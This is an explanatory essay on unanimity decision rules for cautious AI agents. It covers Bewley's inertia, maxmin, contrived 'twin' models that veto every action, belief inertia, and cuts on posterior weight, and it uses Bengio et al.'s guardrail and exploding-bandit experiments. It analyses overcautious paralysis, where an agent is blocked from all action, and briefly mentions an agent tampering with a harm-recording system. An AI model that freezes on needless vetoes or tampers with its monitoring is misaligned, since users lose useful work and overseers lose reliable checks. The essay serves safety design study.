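# Choosing the plausible models for an agent that acts only when all of them agree

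## What does it mean to act only when every plausible model agrees?

In decision theory, a unanimity rule lets an agent change course only if the change is an improvement under every model of the world that the agent considers plausible. Otherwise the agent keeps to a default, the course it was already on. Economists and statisticians worked out most of the mathematics between the 1960s and the 1980s for problems in investment, insurance and statistical inference. More recently, researchers have proposed similar tests to keep AI systems from acting on confident but mistaken beliefs about their situation. The rule's weakness is that a single mistaken model can block every change, so the choice of models matters a great deal.

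### Models, weights and a reservoir gate

A model here gives the probability of each possible outcome of each action the agent could take. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which proposes a design for a cautious learning agent, a world-model takes the history so far and the agent's next action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action a under a model P, usually written E_P[u(a)], is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability under P.

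Each model also has a prior weight, which is the probability the agent gives it before seeing any evidence, and a posterior weight, which is the probability the agent gives it afterwards. The agent computes the posterior weights with Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior weight by the probability that the model assigned to the evidence and then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1.

Consider an agent that controls the gate of a reservoir. It can keep the gate shut, which is worth 0 under every model, or open it. It has twenty models. Under nineteen of them opening is worth +10, and under the last one, the objector, opening is worth −1000. The objector has posterior weight 0.001. The other nineteen share the remaining 0.999 equally, which gives each about 0.0526. An agent that averages over its models computes

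0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1000) = 9.99 − 1 = +8.99

and opens the gate. The objector would need a weight above 10/1010, or about 0.0099, to turn the average negative. That is roughly ten times what it has.

The model that disagrees can have a weight of 0.001 for quite different reasons, and the average is +8.99 in either case. All twenty models may have started at 0.05, and this one assigned the evidence only about one fifty-third of the probability that each of the others did. Or it may have started at 0.001, as a contrived model might, and predicted the evidence exactly as well as the others, in which case nothing the agent has seen counts against it.

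Averaging makes sense to the extent that the weights can be trusted. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a clear-headed person may conclude from the available evidence that any single probability would be arbitrary. His alternative was a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent one uncertain belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinions. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately by Bayes' rule. The set assigns no weights to its distributions, so an agent that consults its twenty models as a set treats the objecting model, with a weight of 0.001, exactly as it treats a model with a weight of 0.0526.

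### Bewley's rule, and why the gate stays shut

The standard account of how to choose with such a set comes from the economist Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated as a working paper in 1986. Bewley wanted to make precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Orthodox theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that of any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Bewley dropped that assumption and kept the others, including transitivity. He proved that the remaining assumptions are equivalent to having a closed convex set of distributions and preferring one option to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. He says the theorem was not new, and credits Aumann, Smith and Walley.

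For a default d, an alternative a and a set C, the resulting rule is:

leave d for a only if E_P[u(a)] > E_P[u(d)] for every P in C.

At the reservoir, the inequality holds for nineteen models and fails for the remaining one, so the gate stays shut. The inequality alone does not explain this, because keeping the gate shut is not unanimously better than opening it either. It is worse by 10 under the nineteen models. The set of models by itself leaves the two options incomparable, and an agent with nothing else to go on could choose either without contradicting its preferences.

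When the models disagree, the agent stays put because of Bewley's second ingredient, inertia, which he regarded as his real contribution. The decision-maker gives up the status quo only for something she prefers. Bewley calls this an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it, and grants that it would be equally rational to move to an option incomparable with the initial position. How well staying put protects an agent therefore depends on the default someone chose for it.

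Bewley had some trouble defining the status quo for a person who plans a whole life in advance, and he offers several versions of the assumption. In the strictest, a new option arrives as a complete surprise, and the person revises her plan only if the revision beats the old plan under every distribution. In another, she can foresee new options, but they must be independent of her other choices. The loosest applies to people who cannot plan for everything and who drop a plan only when they see doing so as an improvement at the time.

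Bewley illustrates a drawback of that last version. Someone will earn either 3 or 5 next period, thinks the chance of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3, and borrows today against next period's income. She plans as though nobody will ever offer her insurance, but then somebody does. The policy fails the unanimity test because it costs more than it is worth if the chance is 1/6. Had she allowed from the start for even a tiny chance of the offer, borrowing slightly more and insuring if she could would have been better at every probability in her range. An agent can get stuck in the same way if its designer fixed the default without considering later options.

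In return, inertia protects against a familiar kind of exploitation. A person with incomplete preferences might switch from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, paying a little money on each round. This cycle is impossible if every switch must be an improvement on the current position under every plausible model.

Another difficulty is that the agent's decision can depend on how options are grouped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a coin whose bias is wholly unknown. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second bet reverses the payoffs. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to +15, so an agent that refuses by default may turn down both if they are offered one at a time. Together they pay 5 whatever happens, so accepting both is better than refusing under every model. Philosophers disagree about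 whether refusing both is a mistake or merely permissible. I think designers can draw a narrower practical lesson, which is that a unanimity agent that tests single steps can block a plan it would have accepted whole.

### The worst-case rule

Unanimity is easily confused with the worst-case rule, or maxmin, which scores each action by its lowest expected utility over the set of models and takes the action with the highest score. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gave axioms for this rule. Maxmin compares the action's lowest expected utility with the default's, even though the two may come from different models. Bewley's rule instead compares the action a with the default d within each model. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) states a version that also allows ties, which requires the minimum over P of E_P[u(a)] − E_P[u(d)]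 to be at least 0. Replacing that minimum with a maximum gives the opposite extreme, where one favourable model is enough.

Hill (2018) explains in *Decision under Uncertainty* that maxmin ranks every pair of options but weakens the sure-thing principle, while unanimity keeps the principle but can leave some pairs unranked. Under this principle, a preference between two acts should not depend on what happens in cases where they give the same result.

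One decision-maker can also use both rules. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives her two preference relations. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. The objective relation may leave many pairs of options unranked, but the subjective one must rank them all because she eventually has to act. Two conditions link the relations. Consistency requires every objectively rational choice to be subjectively rational too. Caution requires her to subjectively rate a constant act, which gives the same result in every state of the world, at least as highly as an uncertain act unless the uncertain act is objectively at least as good. Given these conditions and some standard axioms, a single set of distributions generates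 both relations, the objective one by unanimity and the subjective one by maxmin.

In the working-paper version, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) draw a comparison with criminal law. Proof beyond reasonable doubt ranks the verdicts in only some cases, and the default of "not guilty" decides the rest. A unanimity agent uses its default in much the same way when its models disagree.

When the default has the same expected utility under every model, E_P[u(d)] = c, an agent leaves it for exactly the same actions under either rule. The lowest value of E_P[u(a)] − c across the models is the lowest value of E_P[u(a)], minus c, so it is positive exactly when the action's worst case is greater than c. At the reservoir, c is 0 and opening the gate has a worst case of −1000, so the gate stays shut under both rules.

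They differ when the default is itself risky. Suppose there is a different gate and two models, one predicting a dry spring and the other a flood.

| | Dry spring | Flood | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep shut | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Open | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Open minus shut | −2 | +5 | −2 |

The worst-case agent opens the gate because a worst case of −5 is better than one of −10. The unanimity agent leaves it shut because opening is a loss under the dry-spring model. Opening the gate is like buying insurance, since it means accepting a small loss in good times to reduce the loss in bad ones. Bewley also uses insurance to illustrate the practical difference between the two approaches. Maxmin agents are very apt to buy it, while inertia can explain why people do not.

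The worst-case rule leaves the default d whenever the unanimity rule does, and sometimes when the unanimity rule does not. Suppose an action a beats d under every model, and let Q be the model under which a does worst. Then a's worst value exceeds d's value under Q, which is at least d's worst value.

The unanimity test also doesn't rank the actions that pass it, so the designer has to add a tie-break. Suppose the default is worth 0, one action is worth +1 and +9 under two models, and another is worth +3 and +4. Both actions pass the test. Maxmin would pick the second, because its worst case is +3 rather than +1.

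### Why mixtures of models change nothing

Bewley's theorem gives a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members, whereas the reservoir agent has a list of twenty separate models. Adding the mixtures would not change the agent's decisions, because expected utility under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities under its parts. For example, if the model under which opening is worth −1000 gets probability w, and any other model, under which it is worth +10, gets the rest, then opening is worth 10 − 1010w, which always lies between −1000 and +10. An average of positive gains is positive, so the mixtures never block an action that has a positive gain under every original model. They never permit a blocked action either, because the original models are still in the set. The worst case also stays the same, because an average is never below its lowest term. Gilboa and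 colleagues restate the general result for the version of unanimity that allows ties. With Bewley's strict inequality, an infinite set needs some care. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gain is positive under every model, but the limit of the sequence has a gain of 0 and would block the action if the agent included it.

The convex hull (the set plus all mixtures of its members) contains the average under every assignment of weights, including the posterior average at w = 0.001. So a unanimity agent leaves the default only when an averaging agent would leave it whatever its weights. Removing the model that disagrees therefore changes nothing if the agent keeps a mixture that gives that model a weight above 0.0099.

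### Rarely doing harm, and sometimes acting

A designer might want assurance that such an agent rarely does harm and that it sometimes acts. If the true model is in the set, unanimity ensures the first almost by definition, because the agent leaves the default only for actions that are better under every model in the set, including the true one. "Better" here means higher expected utility than the default, so a sound action can still turn out badly, and an agent that stays with a poor default still does poorly. Unanimity does not ensure that the agent ever acts, since an agent that never leaves the default meets the harm standard perfectly.

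*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measures both how often such an agent acts and how often it acts unsafely. It proposes a checking layer for language-model agents that releases an action only if the action is safe in every "world" still considered plausible, which is a yes-or-no test rather than a comparison of expected utilities. In the paper's simulator, an agent that relied on the single best-fitting world acted in every episode and acted unsafely in 41.2% of them. Requiring safety in every plausible world cut unsafe actions to 2.5% of episodes, but the agent then acted in only 47.2% of episodes, so about 5% of the actions it took were unsafe. When the agent could first run up to two checks to rule worlds out, it acted in every episode and acted unsafely in 2.6%. These results come from a controlled toy setting in which the true world was always among the candidates, and the paper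 presents them only as a proof of concept.

The checks helped by shrinking the set, but the two aims conflict over how large the set should be. Adding a model can only raise the chance that the set includes the truth, and can only reduce the number of actions that pass. At the reservoir, adding a thousand models under which opening the gate is worth +10 would still leave it shut, because one model rules out opening it. The agent will keep the gate shut as long as that model stays in the set, and if the posterior weights are right, it forgoes 8.99 on average each time.

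## Why can a single contrived model block every action?

Under the unanimity rule, adding a model to the plausible set can remove actions from the list the agent may take, but never add any. Let A(C) be the list of actions that beat the default under every model in a set C. If a designer adds a model Q to C, the new list contains only the actions in A(C) that also beat the default under Q, however small Q's posterior weight is.

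When the default is risky, adding a model can make a worst-case agent act. In the example of the gate that faces either a dry spring or a flood, a worst-case agent with only the dry-spring model keeps the gate shut, because that scores 0 and opening it scores −2. Adding the flood model makes the agent open it. A unanimity agent keeps the gate shut with or without the flood model, because the dry-spring model still predicts a loss from opening it.

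### Building a model that no evidence removes

Let G be one of the nineteen models under which opening the reservoir gate is worth +10. A contrived twin, B, takes two steps to build. As long as the gate has stayed shut, B gives every observation exactly the probability that G gives it. Once the agent opens the gate, B predicts a result worth −1000. By Bayes' rule,

w(B | evidence) / w(G | evidence) = [w(B) / w(G)] × [B(evidence) / G(evidence)]

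and the last factor equals 1 until the gate opens. If B starts with a fiftieth of G's weight, it still has a fiftieth of G's weight after ten years of water-level readings. Readings that count against G count equally against B, but if G is the true model, neither will fade.

The agent can tell G and B apart only by opening the gate. If it did and nothing went wrong, B's weight would drop to zero, but the agent won't open the gate while B is in the set. Even a successful trial would eliminate only B. Another copy of G could predict the disaster at the second opening, or at the first opening after dark.

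Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this construction against AIXI, an idealised agent that averages over all computable environments. They choose any computable policy and define an environment that behaves as AIXI's own overall forecast predicts while the agent follows that policy. After the first departure, the environment gives zero reward forever. They then choose a prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, that heavily favours this environment. With their parameter ε set to 0.01, the agent assigns the environment a probability of about 99%, and continues to do so for as long as it follows the policy. Departing is then worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

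An averaging agent falls into this trap only if the bad environment has a lot of weight, but a unanimity agent whose default is the chosen policy falls into it at any weight, as long as the environment is in its set and the default earns some reward there. One such model blocks every action because it penalizes every departure from the default.

Removing that one model would not free the agent to act if its set came from a rich class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof in which every environment in the class has a twin that is identical while the agent follows its policy and disastrous if it deviates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* builds twins for single events and shows why a broad class almost inevitably contains them. A program for the twin only has to run the original model and check at each step whether the event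 has happened, so a class that contains every model computable within suitable limits on time and memory also contains the twins. Every untried action then has a twin, and A(C) is empty.

A rich class also contains models in which staying with the default leads to disaster. These don't help a unanimity agent act, because it needs all its models to favour the change. For a worst-case agent, they lower the default's value to the same minimum as every other action's, leaving all actions tied. When every action has a worst-case value of zero, the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* lets a mentor choose, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The mentor may then take an untried action and so refute a contrived model that the agent could not have refuted alone. The design keeps some of these contrived models on purpose, because its safety theorem relies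 on them.

Exploration is the usual remedy for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. This would sometimes open the gate, but a unanimity agent that explored this way would leave the default because of one model, which its rule forbids.

The same worry has come up in an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that takes the worst case over sets of environments. One participant, who admitted they might have misunderstood the theory, suggested that such an agent might pick the null action forever, because every other action would still have some hypothesis against it. Someone objected that the uncertainty comes from the limits of the hypotheses one can write down, not from an adversary. The first participant replied that this makes no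 difference, since for any reasonable action, some hypothesis probably rules it out either way. That reply is right about the veto, but whether it applies to infra-Bayesian agents depends on which hypotheses they start with.

### Ordinary mistakes are enough

An agent can be paralyzed even if none of its models is contrived. Suppose that an action is better than the default and that each of 100 carefully built models correctly ranks it higher with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 agree on the action is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 20 models it would be 82%, and with 500 it would be less than 1%. For 100 models to agree on 90% of good actions, each could be wrong only about once in 950 cases.

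The number of good actions that pass depends heavily on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Models built from the same data tend to share their mistakes. If 100 models each wrongly blocked the same 1% of good actions, the other 99% would pass, but if each blocked a different 1%, none would.

### An agent that consults every prior

The largest set an agent could consult contains every possible prior. Philosophers call this set a vacuous prior, and it may look like the honest choice for an agent with no information. Evidence updates nearly every prior in the set, but the range of probabilities they assign never narrows, which is called belief inertia.

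The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short derivation. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and they give the evidence probabilities p₁ and p₂, both above zero. A member of the set that starts with probability x for the first hypothesis ends with

p₁x / (p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)x).

This is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it varies continuously in between. So for every number from 0 to 1, some member ends up with that value, whatever the evidence was.

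Suppose one hypothesis says that opening the reservoir gate is worth +10, the other says that it is worth −1000, and the evidence is 100 times as probable under the favourable one. A member that initially gave disaster a probability of one half now gives it 1/101, the break-even point for opening the gate. Every member that began with a higher probability still blocks the action. If the evidence were a million times as probable under the favourable hypothesis, members that began above 0.9999 would still block it.

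Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and sees 500 heads. The set still contains a member for every probability of heads on the next toss. Beta distributions show how this happens. A beta prior has two parameters, α and β, and acts like a record of α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails. After y heads in n tosses, its estimate for the next toss is

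(α + y) / (α + β + n).

A prior with α = 13,000 and β = 1,000 has a mean of 0.93, which falls only to 0.90 after those 500 heads and 500 tails.

People disagree about how much this matters. Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop the theory of imprecise probability, thought we should expect a vacuous posterior from a vacuous prior. He considered such a prior suitable for complete ignorance but of little practical use. Joyce also accepts the inertia, because he thinks learning requires some prior opinion about how data should change one's beliefs, and a person in total ignorance has none. Susanna Rinard concludes instead that the vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief.

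Vallinder argues that the problem extends well beyond coins. If a set must contain every prior compatible with the evidence, and hardly anything rules a prior out in advance, then belief in any proposition stays as imprecise as possible until the evidence logically settles it. He thinks the believer must either admit that the choice of set is partly subjective or add something to the framework, such as weights on the set's members. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, identifies a further problem, which is that an agent's beliefs can depend on whether it became aware of a new possibility before or after the evidence arrived. Bradley (2022), however, argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

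The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Williamson's objection that incomparable options leave the agent unable to decide, which he takes to reveal a flaw in sets of probabilities as an account of belief. The encyclopedia responds that representing such options is one of the reasons for using sets. That may be a fair defence of the account of belief, but an agent that acts only when all its models agree still can't act.

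### Capping the strength of the priors

Excluding priors with extreme starting estimates doesn't solve the problem. Joyce described, without endorsing, a rule that keeps only priors whose initial estimate lies within some interval that stops short of 0 and 1, and which rule out no range of biases entirely. Vallinder proves that for any sequence of tosses, and every value inside that interval, some permitted prior ends at that value. This is possible because a permitted prior can be very hard to shift. The one with 13,000 imaginary heads starts at 0.93, which is not especially extreme, but moving it takes a huge number of tosses.

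Vallinder then suggests that learning would be possible with beta priors that satisfy β/m ≤ α ≤ mβ for some fixed m. This also fails, because the condition limits only the ratio of α to β. That just confines the starting estimate to an interval, so his own theorem applies. With m = 20, the stubborn prior still satisfies the condition. The condition needs to limit the sum α + β, which is the number of imaginary tosses.

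Walley's imprecise beta model does this by fixing the sum at a number s. The starting estimate t can still be anything from 0 to 1, so the set is vacuous about the next trial before any data arrive. After r successes in n trials, the estimates run from

r / (n + s) to (r + s) / (n + s).

With s = 2, eight successes in ten trials give the interval [8/12, 10/12], or roughly 0.67 to 0.83. After n trials the interval's width is s/(n + s), which is 1 before the first trial, about 0.17 after ten and 0.002 after a thousand. Walley developed the method for any number of possible outcomes in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, using the example of predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag of unknown contents. He suggested a value of s between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), which uses this general version.

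Suppose each opening of the reservoir gate is a trial with the same unknown chance of disaster. After n openings without a disaster, that chance is s/(n + s) under the most pessimistic model. Another opening passes the unanimity test only if this is below 1/101. The choice of s alone can therefore double the number of safe openings the agent needs, from more than 100 with s = 1 to more than 200 with s = 2.

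It is also debatable whether 200 would be enough. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with the simultaneous failure of several components, finds that with s = 2 the model's estimates change too fast for outcomes that have never occurred. It recommends a range of values for s, with a larger upper limit that keeps the estimates for these outcomes closer to their starting points. This also applies to a disaster that has not happened yet.

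The cap removes belief inertia only where the agent has trials to learn from. If the agent has never opened the gate, n = 0 and its interval for the chance of disaster is still [0, 1]. The cap also has no effect on a model like B, because readings taken with the gate shut are not trials of opening it.

### Contrived, mistaken or alone in being right

The model that keeps the gate shut might be contrived, like B, which predicts a disaster from an untried action for no reason. It might be an honest but mistaken attempt that, for example, overestimates how much water the gate releases. Or it might be the only correct model of the twenty, because it alone includes a crack in the spillway. In all three cases the agent gets the same value for opening the gate, −1000.

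The agent can sometimes detect a mistaken model without leaving the default. A model that also overestimates the river's flow will predict higher water levels than the gauges show, so its weight will fall. But if the model is wrong only about what happens after the gate opens, the agent will never detect the error from the readings.

It is harder to tell a contrived model that blocks an action from a correct one, because the true model can differ from G in the same way B does. Suppose the spillway really is cracked, but the crack leaves no trace while the gate is shut. The true model then agrees with G on every reading and differs only in predicting disaster when the gate opens, just as B does. The weights don't show which model is correct either, since they reflect only what the designer thought of the two models beforehand.

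An inspection might help, if the default allows one. A model in which the spillway is cracked predicts something about what an engineer will find, so a sound spillway counts against it. B makes the same predictions as G about every inspection, so no inspection can rule out B without also ruling out G.

With the same break-even point, always overruling the only model that disagrees at this gate would benefit the designer on average only if such models were correct less than about one time in a hundred.

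## How can evidence decide which models get a say?

A designer can set a test so that a model can block an action only while the evidence supports that model well enough, instead of overruling single dissenting models by hand. The test can use only how well each model predicted the evidence, or it can also include the model's prior weight, and the choice matters a lot.

### Comparing how well models predicted

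The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed an early test of this kind in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). Their decision-maker judges how reliable each candidate probability distribution is, discards those below a threshold she chooses, and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. A cautious person sets a low threshold and so keeps more distributions.

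The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider tied the test to evidence in *Learning under Ambiguity* (2007). A model's likelihood is the probability it assigned to the evidence. In its simplest form, their likelihood-ratio cut uses a number c between 0 and 1 and keeps a model P if

P(evidence) ≥ c × (the highest likelihood of any model).

When c = 1, only the best-fitting models remain, and as c approaches 0, almost all models remain. The agent repeats the test after each observation, so a model that is excluded can return if later evidence favours it.

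In the reservoir example, whether the cut removes the objector depends on how the objector got its weight of 0.001. If all twenty models started at 0.05, the objector's likelihood is about 1/53 of the others', so c = 0.05 removes it but c = 0.01 does not. If it started at 0.001 and predicted the evidence as well as the others did, no value of c removes it. The cut also can't separate the contrived twin B from G while the gate stays shut.

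The likelihood-ratio cut also fails when the class of models is very rich. Suppose a fair coin produces a particular sequence of 100 heads and tails. Under one model in the class, the coin was certain to produce that sequence, so this model has a likelihood of 1. The true model has a likelihood of 2^−100, and the cut excludes it at any practical value of c. Prior weights can prevent this, because a designer can give very little weight to a model that specifies all 100 tosses.

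### Ranking models by posterior weight

Rank the models from heaviest to lightest by posterior weight, w₁, w₂ and so on, and let Sₙ be the total weight of the first n. The mass cut takes models from the top until their total exceeds β, which means that it

keeps model n if Sₙ₋₁ ≤ β.

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* chooses its models this way. The relative cut instead

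keeps model n if wₙ ≥ α × Sₙ,

so a model needs at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all heavier models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, used this rule for an agent that copies a human. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, adopted it for a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the action looks too dangerous.

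At the reservoir, the nineteen models in favour of opening the gate have a combined weight of 0.999, so the mass cut drops the objector if β is below 0.999. For the relative cut, S₂₀ is 1, so any α above 0.001 removes the objector. The gate then opens. Unlike the likelihood-ratio cut, both cuts work the same way regardless of how the objector got its weight. If the designer gave it a prior weight of 0.001, these cuts can exclude it before the agent has seen any evidence.

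A large α can produce odd results. Among the nineteen equal models, the nth has 1/n of the total weight of the first n, so with α = 0.1 the relative cut keeps only ten of them. Which ten it keeps depends on how the designer breaks ties.

The relative cut always keeps the heaviest model. It also keeps every model that weighs at least α, because Sₙ is never more than 1. A fixed cut at α could leave the set empty. With α = 0.1, for example, none of the twenty models would qualify, and the agent would approve every action because an empty set contains no disagreement.

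The mass cut with β = 1 − α keeps all of those models too, but it may also keep many others. Suppose one model has weight 0.5 and a million others share the rest equally. With α = 0.001, the relative cut keeps only the heavy model. The mass cut with β = 0.999 also keeps about 998,000 of the others.

Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the size of the set. If model n passes the relative cut, then wₙ ≥ α(Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ), which rearranges to Sₙ ≥ Sₙ₋₁/(1 − α). Each extra model therefore multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at w₁ and cannot exceed 1, so a set of N models requires

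w₁ / (1 − α)^(N−1) ≤ 1.

With α = 0.001 and a top weight of 0.1, this allows about 2,300 models. The ranking implies a tighter limit. The lightest model in the set has at least a fraction α of the set's total weight, so every member does, and the set can hold at most 1/α models, or 1,000 here. With a top weight of 0.1, the maximum is 901, with one model at 0.1 and 900 at 0.001. The set shrinks as the evidence comes to favour one model, and with a top weight of 0.99 it can hold at most 11.

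### Why the true model stays in the set

A cut is safe only if it rarely removes the true model. The proof that the relative cut meets this condition works by tracking 1/w, where w is the true model's posterior weight.

Let P*(z) be the probability that the true model gives to the next observation z, and let M(z) be the weighted average of the probabilities that all the models give it. Bayes' rule changes w to w × P*(z)/M(z), so 1/w becomes

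(1/w) × M(z)/P*(z).

The average of this new value is the sum, over all possible observations z, of the value times P*(z). P*(z) cancels, leaving 1/w times a sum of M(z) that is at most 1. So 1/w never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives equal weight to the true model and to one under which heads has a probability of 0.8. The true model's weight w is 0.5, so 1/w is 2. After heads, w falls to about 0.385 and 1/w rises to 2.6. After tails, w rises to about 0.714 and 1/w falls to 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average of 1/w after the flip is still 2.

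An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how far such a quantity can climb. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. In gambling terms, nobody can have more than a one in a hundred chance of multiplying their money by a hundred in a game that isn't in their favour. Taking k = 1/δ, the true model's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, with probability at least 1 − δ. So if

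α < δ × (the true model's prior weight),

the true model stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

This result covers the agent's whole lifetime at once, and it allows the agent's actions to influence what it observes. While the true model is in the set, the set's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability of harm, so a guardrail that compares this estimate with a fixed limit will never approve an action whose true risk is above the limit. The unanimity rule gets the same protection. All of this requires the true model to have some prior weight.

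Suppose each of the twenty reservoir models has a prior probability of 0.05 and the designer sets α = 0.002. The relative cut drops the objector, and the probability that it ever drops the true model is at most 0.002/0.05, or 4%, whichever model is true. If the objector's prior were 0.001 and it were the true model, the bound would be 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

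Bengio and colleagues also show that the guarantee on the true model's weight can't be much improved without further assumptions. Their example has two models. The true one gives the first observation a probability of δ, while the other gives it a probability of 1. If that observation occurs, the true model's weight is multiplied by roughly δ. It never recovers, because the two models make the same predictions from then on.

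The true model's posterior weight tends towards 1 under the stronger assumptions that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two models predict the same distribution. After enough data, the agent can rely on whichever model has the highest product of posterior weight and estimated harm, because that model's estimate will be at least as high as the true one. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover pairs like G and B.

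### Why a safe cut keeps contrived models

The cut must be low enough to protect a true model with a small prior weight, but a cut that low can fail to remove contrived models. Suppose the true model G has a prior weight of 0.05 and a contrived model B has a fiftieth of that, or 0.001. For the guarantee to hold with δ = 0.01, α has to be below 0.0005. If G and B fit the evidence equally well, then as the other models fade, G's weight approaches 50/51 and B's approaches 1/51, or about 0.02. That is about forty times the weight B needs to stay in the set, so the gate remains shut. Strong evidence for G can even bring B back into the set after it has dropped out.

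The problem also arises more generally, under priors that favor simple hypotheses. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of a hypothesis's description. If G takes L bits to describe and B takes k more, a safe α is below δ × 2^−L, while B's weight settles near 2^−k. B therefore stays in the set unless k is greater than roughly L + log₂(1/δ). With δ = 0.01, excluding B would require the extra clause that turns G into B to be about 7 bits longer than G's entire description. But the clause only has to describe one event and the disaster that follows. An α low enough to keep a complicated true model will therefore usually also keep contrived versions of it that add only a short clause.

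Simple theories that fit even an arbitrarily large dataset may treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and nobody has yet bounded how much it would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

However, the designer sometimes wants to keep a twin. Suppose the agent learns about harm from a recording system. One model predicts when harm will occur, and its twin predicts when the system will record harm. The evidence can't separate them while the system works properly. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the set until the system first fails. If the model of actual harm counts tampering with the system as harmful, the agent could use that model to avoid tampering even once.

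### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the relative cut on a small problem they call an exploding bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown average rewards. This one has ten arms, each with a list of ten 0s and 1s that the agent knows. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a 1, and the actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2^10 possible hidden lists, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories.

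If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the threshold near the average reward they expected from the best arm, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps. The agent picks arms at random but favours those that look more rewarding, and it learns something about the other arms from each reward because all the arms depend on the same hidden list.

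The guardrail blocks an arm if its probability of exploding exceeds a limit C under any theory in the set. If it blocks every arm, the episode ends. For comparison, the researchers also ran a guardrail that averages over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and one that is given the true theory. They averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

With α close to 1, few theories stayed in the set and the guardrail rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent. The agent generally earned more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 it eventually lost more from early explosions than it gained. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, the results resembled those of the averaging guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions.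 The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the relative cut to plain averaging at those settings. A guardrail based on the product of weight and estimated harm was about as conservative as the relative cut with a low α.

Even knowing the true theory isn't enough if C is too high. The cheating guardrail, which knows that theory, had almost no explosions when C was small but many at C = 0.1. A 10% risk at every step would add up to a 93% risk over 25 steps.

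The theorem's guarantee applies only at the cautious end of the range. The true theory's prior weight is 1/1,024, so α must be below about 0.001 for any guarantee and below about 0.00001 for a 99% guarantee. At that lower setting, every theory starts in the set, including the one in which the hidden list is all 1s and every arm has its highest possible average. The agent may then have no permitted arm that could show this theory is false.

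In another test, the agent chose arms uniformly and the guardrail did not intervene. With a large α, the highest risk estimate in the set was at least the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the highest estimate at a large α was usually too low.

### Asking for help when the models disagree

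Cohen and colleagues use the relative cut for an agent that can ask a human demonstrator for help when its models disagree. The agent, an imitator, tries to act as the demonstrator would in an environment that never resets. Its models predict the demonstrator's actions rather than their outcomes. For each available action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the demonstrator choosing it, and takes the action with that probability. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

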